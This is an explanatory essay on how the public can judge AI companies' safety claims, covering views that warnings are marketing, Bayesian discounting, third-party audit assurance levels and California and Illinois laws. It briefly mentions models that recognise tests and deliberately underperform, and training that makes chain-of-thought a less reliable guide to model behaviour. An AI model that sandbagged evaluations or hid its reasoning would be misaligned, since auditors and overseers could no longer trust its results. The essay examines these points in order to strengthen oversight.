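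Discounting a claim means giving it less weight because the speaker gains if people believe it. Anderson told laypeople to suspend judgment when the experts have not yet agreed. Newport would have them do so whenever the company is the only source, however confident its staff are. Sceptics need only think that the company would have said much the same thing if the claim were false, not that it is lying.

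### Model announcements as advertising

A large developer spends billions of dollars on its models and hopes that each release will attract billions more from customers and investors. Sceptics conclude that readers should treat release announcements and the accompanying technical documents as advertising, where the seller chooses which facts to include.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work as a safety engineer at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, makes this case about Mythos. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Khlaaf called the announcement "a marketing post" and noted that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Readers can't judge the model's usefulness or danger from the number of vulnerabilities alone. If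 it raised 500 false alarms while finding 3,000 real vulnerabilities, it would save human experts a great deal of work, but if it raised 300,000 false alarms, they would still have to do most of the work themselves. If older tools could find the same flaws, Mythos would add little to the danger.

Khlaaf also objected that Anthropic had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation. In a quotation on the AI Now Institute's site, she says that the company could present this decision as a public service and so protect its "safety first" image, while experts lost the chance to check its claims.

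A company can publish a full set of results and readers may still notice only the most striking one. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos succeeded 72% of the time at building a working attack on a version of the Firefox browser that lacked some of its defences. Nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic reported both numbers, so anyone who quoted only the 72% left out a result that Anthropic had published.

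Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI did leave something out. It traces a popular story about GPT-4's alarming behaviour to the model's system card, which did not mention the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. A reader would naturally think the model had done more by itself than it had. The article adds that companies publish system cards voluntarily, though the cards look like the warnings drug companies must print.

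A company can exaggerate without leaving anything out. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise officials to ask whether a company's claims match what it tested. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support much broader claims about a model's ability to reason. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) attributes some of the exaggeration to language that describes software in human terms. A company can use a word such as "reasoning" in a narrow technical sense and let the public take it in the ordinary one.

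### How a warning can sell

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks AI companies do the equivalent, and he calls it "doom trolling". But Ford would never run such a campaign, because it would be telling buyers that its trucks are defective, so sceptics like Newport have to explain why AI companies would gain from theirs.

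The usual explanation is that AI warnings are often frightening because the product works well. A model that can break into almost any computer must be very good at understanding code, which many customers will pay for. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, an employer might have taken this to mean that AI could soon cut its wage bill.

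Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for a related problem. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarises his idea as criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. The paper gives the example of a US senator who objected that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents with great accuracy. He took for granted the manufacturers' claim that the software can read emotions. According to the paper, such criticism could speed up the software's use in hiring and other areas where people have no protection from it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, relays a similar example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta owns a "mind-control ray". A critic who says that Meta can make people buy anything repeats what the company would like its investors to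 believe.

Vinsel was criticising critics, but later writers have applied his term to the companies. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* used it for people who predict disaster while selling something, and Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of the technology. A critic who overrates a product has been too trusting, but a company that overrates its own may be doing so on purpose, so evidence that critics repeat hype is not evidence that companies plan it.

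Sceptics do have evidence about the companies. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous for general release. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* notes that the company later released it, and that withholding it had mainly increased curiosity about OpenAI's work. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes another journalist, Brian Phillips, who sees the withholding of Mythos as a repeat of an old industry tactic. *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* (Brennan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an academic in Dublin also attributed to marketing Anthropic's warning that advanced AI might escape human control.

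A month later, Anthropic ran a commercial about the dangers of AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it to suggest that the technology could wipe out humanity. Playtech's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea* describes a burning house, surveillance cameras, and a cemetery that appears just after a voice asks who will hit the brakes. The commercial ends with a slogan about finding hope in hard questions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he first thought it was a parody. The commercial clearly shows that Anthropic uses fear to promote itself. But it is little evidence of whether Anthropic's findings on Mythos were accurate, since a company can advertise a danger whether or not it is real.

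### Reassurances and warnings have different incentives

An AI company has a clear incentive to overstate how safe its model is, because almost everyone it depends on wants to hear that the model is safe. Customers want a product they can rely on, investors want to avoid lawsuits, and officials would rather not have to intervene. Suppose outsiders think there is a 70% chance that a safeguard works, and that the company is 95% likely to say it works if it does and 80% likely to say so if it doesn't. The company's statement should raise their confidence only to about 73%.

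Sceptics also point to the companies' conduct. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to the harm its products could already do. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, for example. *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses the company's leaders of retreating from safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. If these criticisms are right, they are reasons to doubt Anthropic's promises or reassurances. They are much weaker reasons to doubt its warnings, because a company that is careless about safety might well build something dangerous.

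A warning can help or hurt the company that makes it. Newport's essay for the New York Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, suggests that warnings could make the technology look more powerful as companies prepare to sell shares to the public, and could attract engineers from a culture where talk of doom is common. *The Psychology of AI Doom* adds that a company which warns about AI can present its own product as the safe alternative to its competitors'. It also describes people who began with mild warnings and gradually became more alarmist as they received attention and praise, which could happen to someone who is completely sincere. But a warning can also drive buyers away, and Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* that this might be happening to Anthropic. A frightening enough warning could also lead governments to restrict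 the product.

The two kinds of doubt can also lead to opposite conclusions about what to do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, less than three months after it had said no existing safeguards were sufficient. The company said new safeguards would stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. Someone who thinks the original warning was exaggerated will see little wrong with the release, while someone who accepts the warning but doubts the new safeguards should be alarmed. Advice to disbelieve Anthropic therefore doesn't much help an official decide whether to object.

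### How much to discount a warning

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a warning counts as evidence, including when the speaker may benefit from giving it. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and its developer then warns them that it is. How far they should change their minds depends on how often the developer would give the same warning about a harmless model.

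| The developer | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns selectively | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| Warns about nearly everything | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 33% |
| Could be either, at even odds | 90% | 45% | 2 | 46% |
| Warns equally often either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

In 1,000 such cases, 300 models are dangerous and 700 are harmless. The selective developer warns about 270 of the dangerous models and 70 of the harmless ones, so 79% of its warnings are correct. The developer that warns about nearly everything also warns about 270 of the dangerous models, but it warns about 560 of the harmless ones too, so only 33% of its warnings are correct. Newport's advice to discount claims "almost entirely" fits the second developer well.

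Outsiders often can't tell which kind of developer they are listening to. If they consider the two kinds equally likely, the chance of a warning about a harmless model is 45%, the average of 10% and 80%, and a warning should raise their belief that the model is harmful to 46%. This is below the midpoint between 33% and 79%, the figures for developers known to be indiscriminate and selective, because the warning is also evidence about which kind of developer gave it. The indiscriminate developer warns in 83% of all cases and the selective one in 34%, so anyone who hears a warning should think there is a 71% chance that it came from the indiscriminate one.

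The outsiders should ignore a warning completely only if the ratio is exactly one, and even then they should still believe there is a 30% chance of serious danger. A sceptic who shows that a warning is worthless removes one reason for concern, but she needs separate evidence that the model is harmless. A 30% chance of serious harm can be enough to justify precautions.

The calculation also suggests checking a company's record for models it judged not dangerous enough to withhold. Newport notes that Anthropic said its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 exploitable vulnerabilities, and he takes this as a sign that Mythos was nothing new. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and held Mythos back, so it was not treating every model with such abilities as too dangerous to release. That is some evidence that the company is selective, though it comes from only two models.

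### Whether companies believe their own warnings

Newport argues that a company which sincerely expected its work to cause a catastrophe would stop immediately and try to make its competitors stop too. AI companies are continuing their work, so in his view they are either behaving monstrously or exploiting the public's anxiety for money.

Newport's argument is stronger as a moral criticism than as a reason to disbelieve the warnings. A company might think that less cautious competitors will build the same technology anyway, and that the world is better off if a more cautious company builds it too. Newport finds this excuse absurd, but people can sincerely believe a poor excuse. Companies also sometimes continue work they know is harmful. One reader replied to Newport that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about the risks of their business and hid them. If both sincere and insincere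 companies would keep building, then a company's decision to keep building is little evidence of whether it is sincere.

A sincere warning can also be wrong. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismissed the fuss about Mythos as "BS from self-delusion". Staff who have spent years worrying about dangerous AI may read an ambiguous test result as confirmation of their fears. On this view, Anthropic's warnings should be discounted even if its motives are entirely honest.

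### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of Anthropic say that publishing long lists of its own mistakes would be a very unusual way for a company to sell software to businesses. Anthropic has admitted, for example, that it accidentally trained a model against its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Such training can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the error.

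The Straits Times column answers that companies may admit some faults so that readers will trust the rest of what they say. Studies going back to the 1940s show that people, especially educated or sceptical people, find an argument more persuasive if it admits its own weaknesses. This explains small or flattering admissions better than it explains Anthropic's admission of the training error, which makes the company look careless without making its model look more powerful. Still, an admission supports only what it admits, and this one does little to show that the model is as capable as Anthropic says.

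Sceptics also answer that investors may reward alarm even if customers dislike it. TPI Media Group carried a report that awe at Anthropic's technology is good for its business and would make its shares more attractive if it went public. The motive is plausible, but none of these critics measures whether warnings raise a company's value. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the Mythos announcement, so its later success can't simply be credited to fear. Withholding a model can also cost a company sales. Planet Earth and Beyond suggests that Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve more users, in which case it lost fewer sales than it seemed to. Its source for the shortage is a memo from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

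That choice of source illustrates another objection, that sceptics often demand less of evidence on their own side. Newport cited the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that small, cheap models had reproduced much of Mythos's analysis, and then presented an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort as a separate finding. A reader pointed out in the comments that both came from the same experiment, which Fort had carried out with the company AISLE. AISLE had given the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, and it says in its own report that the models would do no better, and might do worse, if they had to search a whole program unaided. AISLE also has its own AI system for finding flaws, which gave it a commercial reason to play down Mythos, and Newport would hardly have accepted evidence with these weaknesses from Anthropic.

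Sceptics can reply that the company should carry the burden of proof because it holds the evidence. Outsiders could not run a better comparison without access to Mythos. This excuses critics for having only weak evidence, but it does not make that evidence stronger. The same standard should apply to forecasts. Jones complains that the industry's alarms have not come to pass, but one of his targets is an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone over roughly the next ten years at 10%, a forecast that cannot have failed within weeks.

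Newport's proposal would leave outsiders with even less information. He wants AI companies to behave like makers of ordinary consumer products by explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and affirming that they don't intend to cause catastrophic damage. If they all did this, they would all issue the same reassurance whatever they had found in their tests. The public would no longer hear the false alarms, which Newport believes are damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people, but it would also miss warnings about real dangers. Amodei doubts that people would even believe a more cheerful message. In remarks that Simon Willison (2026) reposted, he argues that warnings are not the main cause of the public's hostility to AI and that ordinary people have distrusted companies and governments for decades. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion because some of the warnings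 are his own.

Khlaaf's scepticism avoids this problem because she asks companies to publish more. The AI Now Institute notes that she contrasts unsubstantiated claims about extinction with the established risk assessment methods that engineers use in other fields. The Mythos warning would have been more informative if it had included false-positive rates and a comparison with existing tools. A company with an unremarkable model would have found it harder to produce impressive figures of this kind, although Anthropic would still have measured them itself.

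## The view that independent verification should replace trust in the developer

Heidy Khlaaf's demand that Anthropic publish error rates and let outsiders test Mythos follows an older proposal. She and Helen Toner were among the 59 contributors to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers could demonstrate that their claims about their systems are true. It pointed out that people who board a plane trust its manufacturer because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

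On this view, an outsider needs to know whether someone competent has checked a company's safety claim, what that person was allowed to see, and whether the company could have stopped them from reporting a bad result. She does not have to work out whether the company is honest or how much to discount what it says.

### Claims that someone can check

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims" as well, which they defined as falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. A company makes such a claim if it says its filter blocked 98% of a specified set of dangerous requests, because someone with access to the filter could check the number, but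 not if it says only that it cares about safety. The definition does not require proof, and Brundage and colleagues expected that some claims could be verified with more certainty than others.

The report recommended ten ways to make claims easier to check. Some concern software, such as keeping records of how a system was built and used, and some concern hardware, such as measuring exactly how much computing power a project used. Third-party auditing is the most important for judging safety claims, because an auditor can examine material under secure conditions that a developer has good reason to keep secret, then tell everyone else whether the developer's claim is accurate.

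In 2020 nobody had established how to audit an AI system, so "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. The paper also cautioned that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### What an auditor would examine

Miles Brundage is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which works out the idea in much more detail. The auditors it proposes would check a company's safety and security claims and compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Several of the paper's many authors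 work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably gain if audits became common. But the proposal is easier to assess than a safety claim because readers can see the whole argument.

The paper's main concern is that an auditor may assess what she examined correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which it calls an abstraction error. She might find that the public chatbot is well controlled, but the company's staff might use a more dangerous model internally. The company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after she leaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm as part of a larger system that carries out many steps by itself. Or the weights might be stored on a poorly protected server, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards she tested.

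On this view, auditors should study the company as a whole. They would examine all its important models, not only the famous one. They would also check its computing hardware, because a company that can't account for its computing power may have trained an undisclosed model. Finally, they would study how the company makes decisions, including who wrote a safety document and under what pressure.

Audit findings would also need to expire, because AI companies change their products constantly and a finding can become misleading within days. The paper proposes that every finding specify the version and settings it applies to, and lapse automatically when these change significantly. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year and again after a major release or incident. They would use software to monitor the parts that change fastest.

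### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with equally favourable conclusions may deserve very different amounts of confidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how thoroughly the auditor investigated. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape her | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
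| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; she can query several versions of the model and switch some safeguards off, and sees a few internal documents | She found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of records, interviews with staff | She reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas she did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
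| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | The company is obeying agreed restrictions, even if it has tried hard to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

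The lower two levels are meant to catch mistakes and the upper two to catch lies. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, and she checks that the model she tested is the one the public is using. This should expose a company that was sloppy or reported only its best results, but one that set out to deceive her could probably still succeed. AAL-3 would expose most deception. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

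They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all of the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage among the first audits to reach even AAL-1.

An audit at AAL-1 can show that a company has not made certain glaring mistakes, but it can't show that the company is honest, because the audit is based on the assumption that it is. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes that verification will replace trust. Such an audit should reassure people who already think that a developer is careful but fallible, but people who think that the developer lies have much less reason to be reassured.

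### One claim through an assessment

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon. An assessor first has to make the claim precise enough to test, by establishing what the company means by a novice, which version of the model it is describing, and what the model's help is compared with. If the novice could find the same instructions in a library, the model has added little. California law similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is already public in much the same form.

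The company then supplies its evidence, which might include the model's scores on questions about viruses, its attempts to plan laboratory work, and the opinions of biologists who have used it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how experts gave such opinions on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They tried biological scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. They used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, however harmful. A test of the ordinary version may show only that the model refused to help, and a malicious user might find a way around the refusal.

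*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment. One is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun the developer's tests, starting with any result that fell just short of the danger threshold. The Forum reports that repeating tests often uncovers subtle problems, such as errors in the original procedure or scores that change with slight differences in wording. The assessor would also ask whether the tests measure the right thing. A model could do badly on questions about pathogens and still be good at the practical steps that usually defeat a novice, and repeating the questions would never reveal this. Finally, the assessor would look for unstated assumptions in the company's reasoning from the scores to the claim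 that the model "cannot" do something dangerous.

Robustness means testing the claim by methods the developer did not choose. The assessor writes her own tests and attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. If possible, she also reads the model's chain of thought, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Supplementation means lending the company expertise or staff it lacks, such as virologists. This can make the company's tests much better, but it gives outsiders the weakest reason to believe the result, because the specialists are helping to build the company's case and may not be judging it.

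Whatever the assessor does, her conclusion will be more modest than the company's claim. She might report that in eight weeks, using a version without safeguards, she reproduced the main tests and found no sign that the model would help a novice much more than public sources do. She might add that she did not examine the versions the company makes for individual customers. Readers who treat these limited findings as equivalent to the company's claim that the model cannot help will trust the model too much.

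Parts of her report cannot be public, because the test questions might help someone who wanted a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The summary would give the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. The full report would also record any reservations and anything the company refused to show. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections would go on record.

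### The terms on which outsiders test models

Current practice falls well short of replacing trust with independent verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had little or no more access than an ordinary user. Those with more had usually negotiated it privately, under contracts the public could not read. OpenAI has been more open than most about these arrangements, and in November 2025 it published extracts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release.

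Some of the terms support independence. The company offers to pay every assessor and says that no payment depends on the results. It has given testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, direct access to the chain of thought.

The terms on publication are more restrictive. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The company says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit its grounds for refusing. They also treat everything a tester learns from using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. This applies to each version of a model, so a worrying result from an early version that is never released stays secret unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, so OpenAI does not use it only to suppress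 bad news, but readers cannot tell what else testers found.

A company's power to block publication makes even the reports it allows weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious fault. A competent tester gives a clean report 95% of the time if there is no fault and 20% of the time if there is one. A clean report from a tester who was always going to publish lowers the chance of a fault to about 8%. Now suppose the company hires three such testers, who work independently, and releases one clean report if it receives any. If the model is faulty, there is a 49% chance that at least one tester will miss the fault. A reader who knows the company works this way and sees an identical clean report should put the chance of a fault at about 17%.

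A company could easily remove this doubt by announcing who will test a model, and what they will test, before anyone knows the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends registering test plans in advance, as scientists do, and using standard contracts so that companies can't choose an auditor who will do what they want.

### Laws against false statements

A law can discourage false claims even if nobody audits them. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

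AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which forbids these developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means roughly a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone would not protect a developer whose tests were too poor to give it a reasonable basis for what it said.

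The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances. A developer that knowingly invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors would seem to break the law, although a prosecutor would have to prove that the danger was invented.

The law also gives commitments some legal force. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and can be fined for not following it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

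The penalties are small. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. By April 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, or about $1 million every 18 minutes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and added the exception for good faith. If a court found that a company had lied about a catastrophic risk, the company would probably lose far more money from departing customers than from fines, but somebody would first have to discover the lie. The law helps a little by protecting employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations to the authorities.

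Fear of a lawsuit could also make companies say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the ban gives them a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This criticism is fair for interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally and safely say nothing. It applies less to formal documents, because a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new frontier model. The summary must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer may comply by saying there were none.

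### Compulsory audits and voluntary pledges

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York. It was also the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. In its account, the earlier state laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the code of practice under the AI Act fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the laws of California and New York cover only in part.

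The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may make her read it on its premises and restrict her notes. She must describe her methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and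 $3 million for later ones.

The audit checks only whether the company has complied with the law, which mostly requires it to write a framework and follow it. A developer could therefore pass easily with a weak framework and might fail with a demanding one. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly criticizes AI regulation in general for seldom setting any safety standard for an auditor to apply.

The Illinois audit could be more useful for judging public claims because the state copied California's ban on false statements into the section of the law that the auditor has to check. Read literally, the law requires someone with access to the company's internal records to consider each year whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were misleading, but auditors may not read their duty that way. The company also decides what to redact, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety,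 and has to send the state only the redacted copy of the audit report.

Companies have also voluntarily promised to accept outside checks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

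The accord and the Illinois law both provide for an auditor, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The pledges could be more useful than either if embedded evaluators get the continuous access that AAL-3 requires, which no state demands. That depends partly on whether the evaluators may publish their findings without permission. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also come to share its staff's perspective. The California law could give such pledges some indirect force, since a developer that falsely claimed to have embedded evaluators might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

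### Who checks the auditor?

An outsider who relies on an auditor has to ask why the auditor should be believed. If a regulator vouches for the auditor, the same question arises about the regulator. Hardwig found that laypeople face this problem when they ask experts to rank other experts. An audit seems only to add another party that the outsider has to trust.

Supporters of auditing can reply that the extra link is easier to judge. A layperson who can't tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was good can still find out who paid the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, whether the company could suppress the report, and what would happen to the auditor if it was wrong. These are indirect signs of the kind Goldman recommended, so people still have to read such signs when claims are verified. But a society can arrange audits so that the signs are good, which outsiders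 can't do with a developer's character.

The most familiar weakness of independent verification is that auditors may depend on the developers they audit for income. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as an example of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a safeguard is sound, and an independent auditor approves 95% of sound safeguards and 20% of faulty ones. Her approval should raise the reader's confidence to 83%. An auditor who is afraid of losing the client might approve 98% of sound safeguards and 70% of faulty ones, so her approval should raise it only to 58%. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but this does not solve the problem because the auditor may still want to be hired again next year.

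In other industries, auditors often have to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their fees. AI auditors may find such a limit impossible to meet because so few companies build the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a system in which the audited company does not pay its auditor directly, and calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, it would make this a requirement. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused trouble elsewhere.

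On access, they propose that an auditor draw the unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Otherwise a developer could get a clean report by hiding unfavourable evidence. They also want secure facilities where the company can't watch the tests, since a company that knows the questions can train its next model to pass the tests.

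Too much or too little liability can distort an auditor's judgement. A small firm may fear that a huge developer will sue it over an honest but damaging report, and so decline to audit the most dangerous models, where an outside check would be most useful. With complete immunity, on the other hand, auditors would face few consequences for carelessness. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised good practice. It also cites evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign them.

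Finally, the auditors themselves need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to oversee the accountants who audit public companies. The authors want a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reached the same conclusion. Several governments would appoint its members, and outsiders would hold a substantial share of the seats, so that neither the AI industry nor the auditors could control it. The authors do not want governments to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to recruit enough experts and because this would concentrate too much power over AI in one place.

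Finance also shows the limits of such arrangements. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal despite having auditors, and accountancy still struggles with conflicts of interest decades after scandals led to its reform. The chain of checks ends in a public body that can make mistakes or come under political pressure. The chain is still better than relying on the developer alone if the people at each stage can find errors that the previous stage missed and are free to report them.

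Audits are also much better suited to claims about the past than to promises about the future. An audit can establish what a company tested, what a model did, and whether managers followed their own rules before the last release, but not whether they will follow them before the next one, when a competitor may be ahead and the safeguards may be late.

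## The view that accurate claims are not enough without shared interests

Even if an auditor confirmed everything a developer says about a model's dangers, some people would still have good reason to object to its release. They might accept the estimate of the risk but think the company should not take that risk. In his work on public health advice, Matthew Bennett argues that people can have good reason to believe what an expert tells them without having good reason to do what she recommends.

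Bennett distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing something because another person says it is true, from recommendation trust, which is believing that one should do something because another person recommends it. An expert can earn epistemic trust by being competent and honest, but to earn recommendation trust she must also base her advice on what matters to the person she is advising.

### The doctor and the form

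In Bennett's example, a doctor tells a patient that if someone's heart stops outside hospital, CPR has a 20% chance of saving them. The patient has good reason to think the doctor competent and sincere, so by Hardwig's principle about deferring to experts, she has good reason to believe the figure. The doctor then recommends that she sign a form refusing CPR, because it would probably fail and the attempt could be distressing.

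The doctor may have good reasons for this advice, such as having seen many patients suffer broken ribs and severe pain only to live a few more days. But the patient may believe that doctors should always preserve life, and may see no value in a dignified death. Then the doctor's reasons for recommending the form do not give her good reason to sign it, even though she does not doubt his competence or sincerity.

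If Hardwig's principle worked for recommendations, then having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to think you should do something would give you good reasons to do it. The patient is a counterexample, because a survival rate is the same whoever hears it, but whether a 20% chance is worth the pain depends on what the patient values. This is a problem for Hardwig because "you should sign the form" looks like a claim his principle ought to cover. Bennett tentatively suggests limiting the principle to claims about non-moral facts.

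He also offers a repaired principle for advice, under which the patient has good reasons to follow the recommendation if she has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons to think it is in her interest. "Interest" here includes things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as giving up smoking, and it can include the welfare of others.

*Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) adapts a case in which a doctor recommends chemotherapy to a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The treatment would lower the risk of the cancer spreading but cause months of great discomfort. She believes everything the doctor says about the disease, but suspects that he has underestimated how much her return to work matters to her. If he understood this and took it into account, she could reasonably follow his advice even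 if he didn't share her values and would have chosen differently for himself.

### What "safe to release" means

A developer that calls a model safe to release is making a factual estimate of the risk and judging that risk acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe these as separate stages of ordinary risk management. Risk analysis establishes how likely and severe a harm is, and risk evaluation is the decision whether to accept the risk.

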